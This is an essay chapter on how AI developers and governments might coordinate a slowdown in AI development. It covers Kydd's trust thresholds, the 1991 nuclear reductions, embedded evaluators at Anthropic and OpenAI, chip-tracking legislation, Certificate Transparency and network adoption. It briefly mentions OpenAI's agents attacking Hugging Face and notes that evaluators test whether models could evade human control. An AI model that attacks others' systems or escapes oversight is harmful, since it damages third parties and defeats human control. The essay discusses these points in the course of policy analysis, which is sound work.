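In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side begin reducing tension by itself, a strategy he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. That side would announce a small concession in advance, carry it out on schedule whatever the other side did, and invite the other side to respond in kind. If the other side did so, the next concession could be larger. Each step had to be easy to check, and none could weaken the first side's ability to retaliate.

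President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. The superpowers signed the test ban treaty within two months, but they had been negotiating a ban for years, so the speech was only part of the reason.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how much trust a state needs for the first step to be worth the risk, which Osgood had not specified. In Kydd's model, a trustworthy state has the preferences of the assurance game, an untrustworthy state has those of the prisoner's dilemma, and neither state knows which type the other is.

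Let t be the chance, in A's estimation, that B is trustworthy and will cooperate. As before, R is the payoff from mutual restraint, T from racing while the other slows, and P from an open race. S is the payoff for being exploited, that is, for slowing while the other races. A trustworthy A slows down if

tR + (1 − t)S ≥ tT + (1 − t)P.

Rearranging gives the lowest level of trust at which slowing pays:

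t ≥ (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

The numerator, P − S, is what A loses by slowing alone, and R − T is what A gains by slowing with B instead of exploiting it. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −2, the threshold is 3/(1 + 3), or 0.75, so A has to be at least 75% sure that B will slow too.

Suppose a tool protects A if B cheats, perhaps by paying A from B's forfeited deposit or by giving A enough warning to catch up. If this raises S to 0, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will cooperate can now cooperate too, but one that is only 40% sure will still race. The threshold reaches zero only if S equals P, so that being exploited is no worse for A than the race it is already in, and few tools are likely to protect A that well.

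### Splitting the risk

Kydd proposes that developers below the threshold divide the slowdown into steps, so that they can learn from the first whether to trust each other with the rest. Suppose A and B each think there is a 40% chance that the other is trustworthy, and the first of two steps carries a share *a* of the total stakes. An untrustworthy developer gets 5, instead of 3, from exploiting its rival. A trustworthy developer slows down in the first step, and does so in the second only if its rival also slowed down in the first.

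An untrustworthy developer expects 1 + 1.6*a* from racing at once, where *a* is the share of the stakes at risk in the first step. It expects 2.6 − 2.2*a* from behaving well in the first step and cheating in the second. It therefore races at once, and so gives itself away, if *a* is at least 0.42. If *a* is smaller, it does better by faking good behavior. A trustworthy developer expects 2.2 − 1.8*a* from slowing in the first step and 1 + 0.8*a* from racing throughout, so it will slow if *a* is no more than 0.46. Above that, slowing is too dangerous. The first step therefore separates the two kinds of developer only if it puts between 42% and 46% of the stakes at risk.

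| | S = −2 | S = 0 (with a protective tool) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust needed to slow down all at once | 75% | 50% |
| Trust needed with a well-chosen first step | 30% | 12.5% |
| Size of first step that works when trust is 40% | 42–46% | 62–86% |

The exact figures come from invented payoffs, but two patterns are useful. A good first step lowers the necessary trust more than the protective tool does, and the two together lower it further. With the tool, the first step also has to be larger, because a step that risks little for an honest developer is just as safe for a dishonest one. This is a problem for Osgood's idea of starting small, since a very small step may start a conversation but isn't much evidence of good intentions.

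### The reductions of 1991

The best-known exchange of unilateral steps took place at the end of the Cold War, without a negotiated treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,000 warheads, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took the country's bombers off alert and asked Moscow to respond. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced further cuts in January 1992.

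Osgood would have welcomed the speed of this exchange, but the first step required little trust. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had dissolved in July, and by then the American short-range weapons in Germany could reach mainly countries that Washington wanted as friends. Bush would have lost very little if Gorbachev had done nothing. With S at 0.9 and P at 1, the formula gives a threshold of only 9%.

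Gorbachev also had his own reasons to act. After the failed coup in August, Soviet warheads were scattered across republics that were about to become independent, and he needed to bring them under control. Bush's announcement gave him an opportunity and probably determined the timing and form of his response, but he might well have withdrawn many of the weapons anyway.

Gorbachev's earlier cuts fit Kydd's theory better. In December 1988 he promised to reduce the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. Soviet forces there had kept governments in power, and a leader planning an attack would have wanted those forces in place. Kydd argues that such sacrifices persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed. Much of this reassurance happened before Bush acted.

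The 1991 pledges also did not provide for inspections. Years later, American officials complained that Russia had not finished eliminating its ground-based warheads, while Russia maintained that it was keeping its pledges. Short-range warheads are small and easy to store, so satellites couldn't settle the disagreement.

### AI companies that let evaluators in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published a three-step plan for slowing AI development. First, every leading developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards that limit the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. A company can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it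 immediately.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work. The company explained that it can't publish all the evidence about its safety, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows that evidence to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk teams have, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

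OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research and Transluce published more of their terms.

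| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can redact | Preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
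| Other limits on publishing | None by veto | Information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three may tell the public how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of Apollo's agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's staff, that they take no payment from OpenAI, and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

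OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought its new safety program fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such programs exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

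### What the evaluators could publish

METR's first detailed results came from work that began before the September pledge. Its staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

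No satellite could have produced that estimate, which bears directly on the pace Amodei wants to limit. But the public has to take much of it on trust. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in its October terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the researchers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

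A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version. White (2026), writing for Anthropic on 4 December, refused but acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy might justify keeping the material from the public but not from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

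Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control describes this dispute well. Anthropic is willing to be checked, but it fears what competitors would learn from the evidence. Redaction reduces that danger, which in Kydd's terms raises S, the payoff for being open while rivals are not. Redaction also makes openness easier to fake, because a company with something to hide could accept evaluators if it could remove most of what they found.

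The evaluators appear willing to criticize their host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, and Anthropic let it publish that finding.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had predicted that the arrangement would not be a meaningful check, arguing that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the AI companies, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. The last objection is the strongest. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its government examiners, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The embarrassment of doing so is some deterrent, though perhaps not enough when a decisive breakthrough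 seems close.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing AI companies' claims about risk. Companies don't yet make standardized claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape control. She still thinks outside evaluators are valuable. Her objection applies less to a simple promise to slow down, since an evaluator with access to the right records could check how much computing power a company had used for training.

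### Whether one company's step led to the other's

Altman's pledge in September was very probably a response to Anthropic's. It came within about a day of Amodei's essay and promised the same kind of access, and Mowshowitz describes it as a response. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) noted that Altman echoed Amodei's language when he backed a slower pace that weekend.

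Anthropic's step is more weakly connected to the agreements OpenAI signed in November. By then, both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its program as a way to keep that commitment and, as Mowshowitz points out, didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI was also under separate pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

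Both companies already had some experience with outside testing. OpenAI has given outside groups early access to its models since GPT-4. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which AI companies let METR test their best internal models and then approved what it could disclose. Some version of the November program might therefore have appeared without Anthropic's example. Anthropic's step probably led OpenAI to make a stronger promise, and to make it sooner. But the program OpenAI set up was weaker than that promise, and the evidence doesn't show that Anthropic's step caused the program.

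This resembles 1991, when one side's announcement prompted a quick reply from a rival that already had its own reasons to act. But Bush and Gorbachev removed weapons, whereas neither company's program requires it to slow any training. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programs may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

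METR now works inside both companies, under separate agreements that the rivals didn't have to negotiate with each other. This may prove more useful than either company intended. If they later wanted to promise each other a slowdown, they would already share an evaluator, though they would still need to give it comparable access and permission to tell each company something about the other.

### Safety in parallel

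The United States and China share no such evaluator. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests an approach that could work without one. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep advancing AI and would reduce the dangers for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Binding agreements would be a bonus. He considers trust between the two governments "both unrealistic and unnecessary" at this point.

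The governments would still talk, and could share warnings about new threats and methods of testing whether a model can design a pathogen or evade human control. Some of these methods might also help the other side build more capable models, so Sheehan would look for exchanges that improve safety much more than capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. China is newer to technical safety research but has more experience regulating AI, including requiring developers to register and test models, so both sides have something to offer.

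Talks would also give each side a better idea of what the other is doing. Without any information, leaders will assume that the other side has abandoned safety to win the race. American officials can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but a detailed discussion soon shows whether those officials have thought about it, because that kind of knowledge is hard to fake. Sheehan says this builds confidence in the other side's understanding, not in its intentions.

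That distinction is also the proposal's weakest point, because a government can fully understand the danger and still decide to race. Suppose a country loses 2 by adopting a safety measure, and each of the two countries gains 3 from it. Each will adopt it alone, because it ends up 1 better off. If adopting the measure means losing 4 instead, neither will adopt it alone, because it would end up 1 worse off, although both would be 2 better off if both adopted it. Countries acting in parallel will therefore adopt all the measures that each gains from adopting alone, but no others.

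Testing models for dangerous abilities is probably a measure of the first kind, since no government wants its own companies to release a tool for making pathogens. Some restraint may be too. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. A long slowdown is much harder to justify alone. Many readers took earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, as a commitment to pause under some conditions whatever its rivals did. Anthropic has since moved away from that impression, and version 3.0 dropped the emphasis on binding commitments. Anthropic was later willing to open up alone, which required much less sacrifice.

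If the two countries are in an assurance game, parallel action could do more. Better information might convince each government that the other is likely enough to slow down, and both might then do so without signing an agreement. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that the governments would then have to adapt quickly.

He also opposes letting China trade safety measures for looser American controls on chip exports, arguing that a half-hearted concession won't produce real safety work. That is persuasive for research and testing, which depend on people who want to do them well, but less so for a limit on training that outsiders could check, because a government can comply fully with such a limit even if it does so reluctantly. If restraint would leave China worse off, someone has to compensate it, and access to chips is one of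 the few things the United States can offer.

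## When suppliers and governments require the tools

The United States could also make access to chips conditional on accepting a particular tool. A supplier of something others need can refuse to sell it to anyone who won't accept the tool. Each customer can then decide whether the product is worth the trouble without waiting for the others to agree. Once most customers have installed the tool, they may be able to use it for wider agreements that they could not have started without it. Google used this method to change how the web handles security certificates.

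### How Chrome spread certificate logs

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a digital document signed by a company called a certificate authority. Any authority can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless or hacked authority endangers everyone. In 2011 intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves a false certificate for Google, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran.

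Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority sends each new certificate to a log and gets back a signed receipt, which the browser checks for. Nobody can change or remove an entry without detection, so a site's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* explains that browser makers can also use the logs to check whether an authority follows its stated practices.

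The logs were a public good that protected sites well only if nearly every authority used them, but each authority had to do extra work that might expose its own mistakes. Google didn't need the authorities to agree among themselves, because by 2018 people did more than half of their web browsing in Chrome, and few sites would pay for a certificate that Chrome rejected. Google's *Certificate Transparency* describes how the company tightened its logging requirement in stages.

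| Date of issue | New certificates that had to be in the logs | Penalty in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2015 | Extended Validation certificates, which require stricter identity checks | Loss of special status, with no warning to visitors |
| From 1 June 2016 | All those from the authority Symantec | Rejection |
| After 30 April 2018 | All publicly trusted certificates | Rejection |

The mild first stage made the second stage possible. In September 2015, Google found in the logs that a Symantec subsidiary had issued a certificate for Google's site without permission. Symantec turned out to have issued many more unauthorized test certificates, and Google then required it to log every certificate it issued.

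Even Google had to give the industry more time. It moved the final deadline from October 2017 to April 2018 and announced the delay after a two-day meeting with certificate authorities and log operators, according to The SSL Store's *Chrome Delays Certificate Transparency Requirement to 2018* (2017). Some certificate authorities acted early, and Wilson (2018) announced that DigiCert would log all its new certificates from 1 February. Enforcement came with Chrome 68. In *Certificate Transparency Compliance Monitoring*, Ristić (2018) expected most users to receive that version in late July.

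*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web*, by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, used data from 2015 to 2018 and found that sites supported the logs on 71% of encrypted web requests. The rule applied only to new certificates, so the remaining unlogged ones disappeared as they expired over the next few years. Apple introduced a similar requirement in October 2018, and Mozilla did the same for Firefox in 2025. Neither had to persuade the certificate authorities to start logging, because Chrome had already done that.

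### Why a condition can replace an agreement

Let V be what access is worth to a customer, A the value of its best alternative, and k the cost of accepting the tool. The customer accepts if V − k is at least A, or

k ≤ V − A.

The formula doesn't include the number of other customers who accept. In the earlier example of six AI companies deciding whether to attend a meeting about an inspectorate, attending never left a company more than 0.5 worse off than staying away. Suppose a chipmaker sold only to companies that attended. If its chips were worth over 0.5 more to each company than the next best chips, every company would attend whatever the others did. The chance of getting the inspectorate would rise from 28% to 100%.

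Bates's question about who supplies an institution applies here, because the chipmaker would need a reason to impose the condition. Google had one because criminals and spies were using false certificates against its customers. A chipmaker has less reason to impose a condition that would annoy its buyers, unless a government requires it to.

The condition also becomes less effective as A rises. If an imported chip is worth 100 to a buyer and a domestic one is worth 60, the buyer will accept a tool that lowers the imported chip's value by up to 40. If the domestic chip improves to 85, the limit drops to 15. For a rival government, k includes the fear that the tool does more than its maker admits. A requirement it dislikes also gives it a good reason to invest in domestic chips, which China is able to build, whereas certificate authorities could not build a rival to Chrome.

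### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA designs most of the chips that train advanced AI, and American export law already limits where it can sell them. A location check could help enforce those limits. In one version, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Singapore, because the round trip to a Singapore server would take at least 38 milliseconds.

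Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a "security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to Legis1. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as mechanisms the department could choose from. A company's statement needs no new technology, but it is unreliable if the company itself is smuggling chips.

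The bill has become slower as well as more flexible. The original version gave the department 180 days to impose the first requirements, while the version the committee passed in March 2026 allows a year. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, also makes a sound objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*: the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move incriminating items off-site before the inspectors arrived.

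As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to passing but was not law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that Senate leaders planned in July to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense act. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the three bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but Congress had yet to release the final text. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

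The final wording of the legislation will affect how soon any chip has a tracker. An amendment Huizenga (2026) offered in June starts with an assessment of which mechanisms might work and what incentives would get the industry to adopt them.

### NVIDIA's objections and its own software

NVIDIA's slogan against such rules was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. NVIDIA argued that hackers would eventually find and use any such feature. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text cannot be read to require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops chips from working in certain places. That answers the objection to this bill, but according to Newsroom America, Foster plans a stricter one, under which an advanced chip would need a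 valid license before it could connect. Anyone able to withdraw that license would have something very like a kill switch.

The industry's other objection was practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could carry out the mandates. He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to reporters who asked it to confirm his account.

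NVIDIA's later actions support Foster. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The announcement came a day before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. NVIDIA has also reportedly made monitoring a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

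A private supplier can therefore impose a condition before a law takes effect, although here the threat of a law probably helped. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far, while a single one-gigawatt data center can hold about 500,000. It also depends on customers running it and agreeing to be customers of record. A smuggler who buys chips through a front company has no partner status to lose once the chips have left the warehouse. Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

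### China's response

The Chinese government reacted before any requirement existed. On 31 July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over suspected security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), their statement cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking and locating features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors. In the following weeks, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20.

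Merely discussing tracking had raised k in the formula. It may also have given Beijing a reason to favor domestic chipmakers, which it wanted to do anyway, and outsiders can't easily separate the two motives. Either way, the condition failed where it would have mattered most for an agreement with China. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defense act (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

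Another of those bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would weaken the condition further by barring sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. The US government can't attach a tool to chips that it won't let China buy. The trackers would mostly be in third countries, where they could help show that chips had not gone to China. American data centers would not need them, because the Chip Security Act covers only chips abroad. But under an agreement to slow down, China would want evidence about the large American data centers.

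Some Chinese experts have a similar complaint about safety standards. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that American institutions write most of the standards for judging advanced models, and write them for American products. Dong thinks terms such as "frontier threshold" also serve as industrial policy by protecting some firms and making export controls look respectable. Dong observes that when Anthropic first released its Mythos model to selected institutions, access followed political alliances more closely than safety records.

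In the same essay, however, Dong disputes the idea that rivals must rebuild trust before cooperating, and recommends building technical verification now so that they need less trust. The checks would have to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Supporters of coordination technology could accept all of that except perhaps joint design, a condition that an American requirement can't meet.

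### Turning an imposed tool into a shared one

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are the most ambitious proposal for building rules into chips. The "guarantee processor" mentioned earlier can prove what a chip has done or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that the first versions may be improvised for particular chips and may not aim at full international trust. The US government could require such a version for its own purposes, then offer it to other countries as the basis for an agreement.

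Aarne and Petrie explain why that offer might fail. Commercial designs usually guard against weaker attackers than a foreign government, and their makers are in a hurry to sell them. An international review could find many of the flaws but might miss a subtle one. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think rivals could reduce this danger by designing a new system together and requiring each side to justify every choice.

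Rivals who can't work together could duplicate the critical parts instead. Each bloc would supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs. Both processors would need protection from tampering, perhaps inside two nested enclosures, one from each bloc. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could still be viable if this raised the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

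A bloc could also build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. But Aarne and Petrie would not let it build its rival's processors, because it could hide a flaw that restricted those chips. Beijing now suspects American chips of something very similar.

The factories would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that representatives of each bloc work on site and that inspectors test about one finished device in a thousand thoroughly. If an attacker had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of picking at least one would be

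1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

This is reasonable protection against secretly training a model on many chips. It does little against the theft of a finished model, because that might take only one compromised device, and inspectors would miss that device 999 times in 1,000.

Joint design and joint supervision both need prior coordination, so a supplier or government can't create them by requiring the tools. The requirement can make them easier to set up later, because a supplier that has already fitted millions of chips knows how to make the parts and has records of where the chips went. The imposed version also wouldn't have to last long. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year, the chips in use today would provide only a ninth of it after two years. At that rate, a jointly designed replacement could cover most computing power fairly soon, much as logged certificates replaced unlogged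 ones.

Nuclear inspection has already made part of this transition, going from a condition of sale to a requirement of a nearly worldwide treaty. From the 1950s the United States supplied reactors and fuel to other countries on condition that they accept American inspections. In the 1960s it began handing these inspections over to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a neutral body with many member states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, then required every member without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections.

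But the agreement was unequal, because the treaty did not require the five recognized nuclear powers to accept inspections. The United States and Britain offered to open some of their civilian sites, partly because countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspection would put their industries at a disadvantage. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987, in a separate treaty. The nuclear case is therefore a good precedent for bringing smaller AI powers into an agreement, but not for bringing in China.

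### Requirements at home

A government has much more power over its own companies. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The commitments are voluntary but now have deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

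The companies will therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. As Cotra warns, companies don't yet make claims an outsider could prove or disprove, and the first audits may differ too much to compare. But because all six companies face the deadline at once, none has to fear being the only one that opened up, which the separate invitations to METR and others could not ensure.

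The government's model testing before release looks more like a requirement. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

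No company legally needs permission to release a model, as the administration can point out, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will probably not treat a request as optional. A licensing system also normally has published criteria and a way to appeal, which is a better objection to the word "licensing". In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

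This secrecy matters for any later agreement. Chinese state television asked for proof that American rules bind American companies, and a framework that is officially voluntary and mostly secret provides little. Washington could offer better proof, without needing China's consent, by publishing the criteria and letting auditors report when a company fails to meet them.

### Whether this only moves the problem

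A critic can reply that a government able to impose tools has already solved a coordination problem at home. Its power over companies depends on courts, taxes and a civil service that took generations to build. Ostrom's complaint about unexplained outside enforcers applies here too.

The reply is historically accurate, but it doesn't show that adopting a new tool requires a new agreement among the companies. The courts already exist, and people created them for other reasons. Google likewise won its users by offering a good browser, and only later used that position to spread the logs. Once an actor has enough power over the others, the coordination that produced this power is no longer an obstacle.

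Governments can still find this power difficult to use. The Chip Security Act had not become law almost nineteen months after its introduction, despite a unanimous committee vote. Its supporters had to overcome industry opposition, accept a longer deadline and attach it to a bill that Congress passes every year. Marketplace credits a security scandal involving Huang with reviving lawmakers' efforts. Legislators have their own collective action problem, and a private supplier such as Google can move faster because it doesn't need to win votes.

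The critic's objection is strongest for the United States and China, since nobody can impose a tool on both. Even so, if each government could bind its own developers through domestic requirements, a slowdown would need the consent of two parties instead of a dozen or more, and the free-riding that Dixit and Olson describe would largely disappear. Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on what inspectors could see and whose equipment they would use.

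## Growth from small groups of users

Many technologies have spread among rivals without anyone imposing them. Telephones and email began with a few people who found them useful, and each new user made them more useful to the next. Coordination technology might also spread by incremental adoption, in which people take it up in small steps or small groups because it is worthwhile to them at the time, without one large agreement at the start. Internet security tools are a good test of this idea, because some have spread to nearly every website while others have been slow to gain users for decades.

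### When joining pays

Suppose a tool costs each user c. Its standalone benefit, b, is what it is worth to a user when nobody else uses it, and each other user adds a to that. With n other users, joining pays if b + an is at least c, which means

n ≥ (c − b)/a.

The critical mass is the smallest n that satisfies this condition. With c = 10, b = 2 and a = 0.5, a lone user would lose 8, and a user breaks even only once 16 others have joined.

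| Cost c | Standalone benefit b | Critical mass | Total losses before reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 68 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that newcomers count only the users who have already joined. The first user then loses 8, the second 7.5, and so on down to 0.5 for the sixteenth, and somebody has to cover those losses or persuade people to bear them. Cutting the cost from 10 to 6 halves the critical mass but reduces the total loss by almost three-quarters. Raising b to 10 eliminates the losses, because even the first user breaks even.

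Only benefits that a user would miss by staying out count toward a, so a public good such as a safer world doesn't. Users also differ in how much they matter to one another. A company that wants to settle a dispute with one supplier doesn't care whether a thousand strangers use the same arbitration software, so its critical mass is one other user, the supplier.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) is the standard economic treatment. In its model, a buyer will pay *r* + *v(y)*, where *r* is their basic willingness to pay and *v(y)* is the value of a network of expected size *y*. These terms correspond to *b* and *an*, except that in *v(y)* each extra user adds less value than the one before. Because buyers have to guess how large a network will become, their guesses can be self-fulfilling. If they expect one seller of incompatible products to dominate,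 they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate.

The same thing can happen in the example above. If there are 30 potential users, each gains 6.5 if all of them join. But if each expects the others not to join, nobody does. When all the products work together, Katz and Shapiro's model has only one equilibrium, partly because it assumes that some buyers want the product even without a network. A few such buyers are enough to start the network.

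Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this delay in "Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation" (1985). If every firm knows that all the others prefer a new standard, they will all switch. The last firm to decide would switch if the rest had, the firm before it can predict this, and the same reasoning works back to the first. But firms that are unsure of one another's preferences may all wait for another to start, even when all of them would gain from switching together. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia". They found that talking helped firms that wanted the same thing but could worsen the inertia when their preferences differed. AI companies in an assurance game might therefore gain a lot from telling one another what they want, as the engineer Jeff Klingner hoped the *Pacing the Frontier* letter would let them do.

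### What helps an internet protocol spread

The internet has no authority that can make everyone adopt a security mechanism. Adoption depends on market pressure, so it is usually partial, as APNIC Labs (2024), the research arm of the Asia-Pacific address registry, told network operators.

Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, compared successful protocols with unsuccessful ones. They concluded that the most important factors at the start are meeting a real need and benefiting early adopters even though the rest of the internet doesn't support the protocol. Success comes most easily when the people who must do the work also benefit most.

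Network address translation lets a whole household share one internet address, and whoever installed it benefited immediately. Multicast, by contrast, needed support from every router along the way. It was meant to let a broadcaster send one copy of a video stream to many viewers across the internet. Network operators would have borne much of the cost while applications received most of the benefit, and the industry chose simpler methods.

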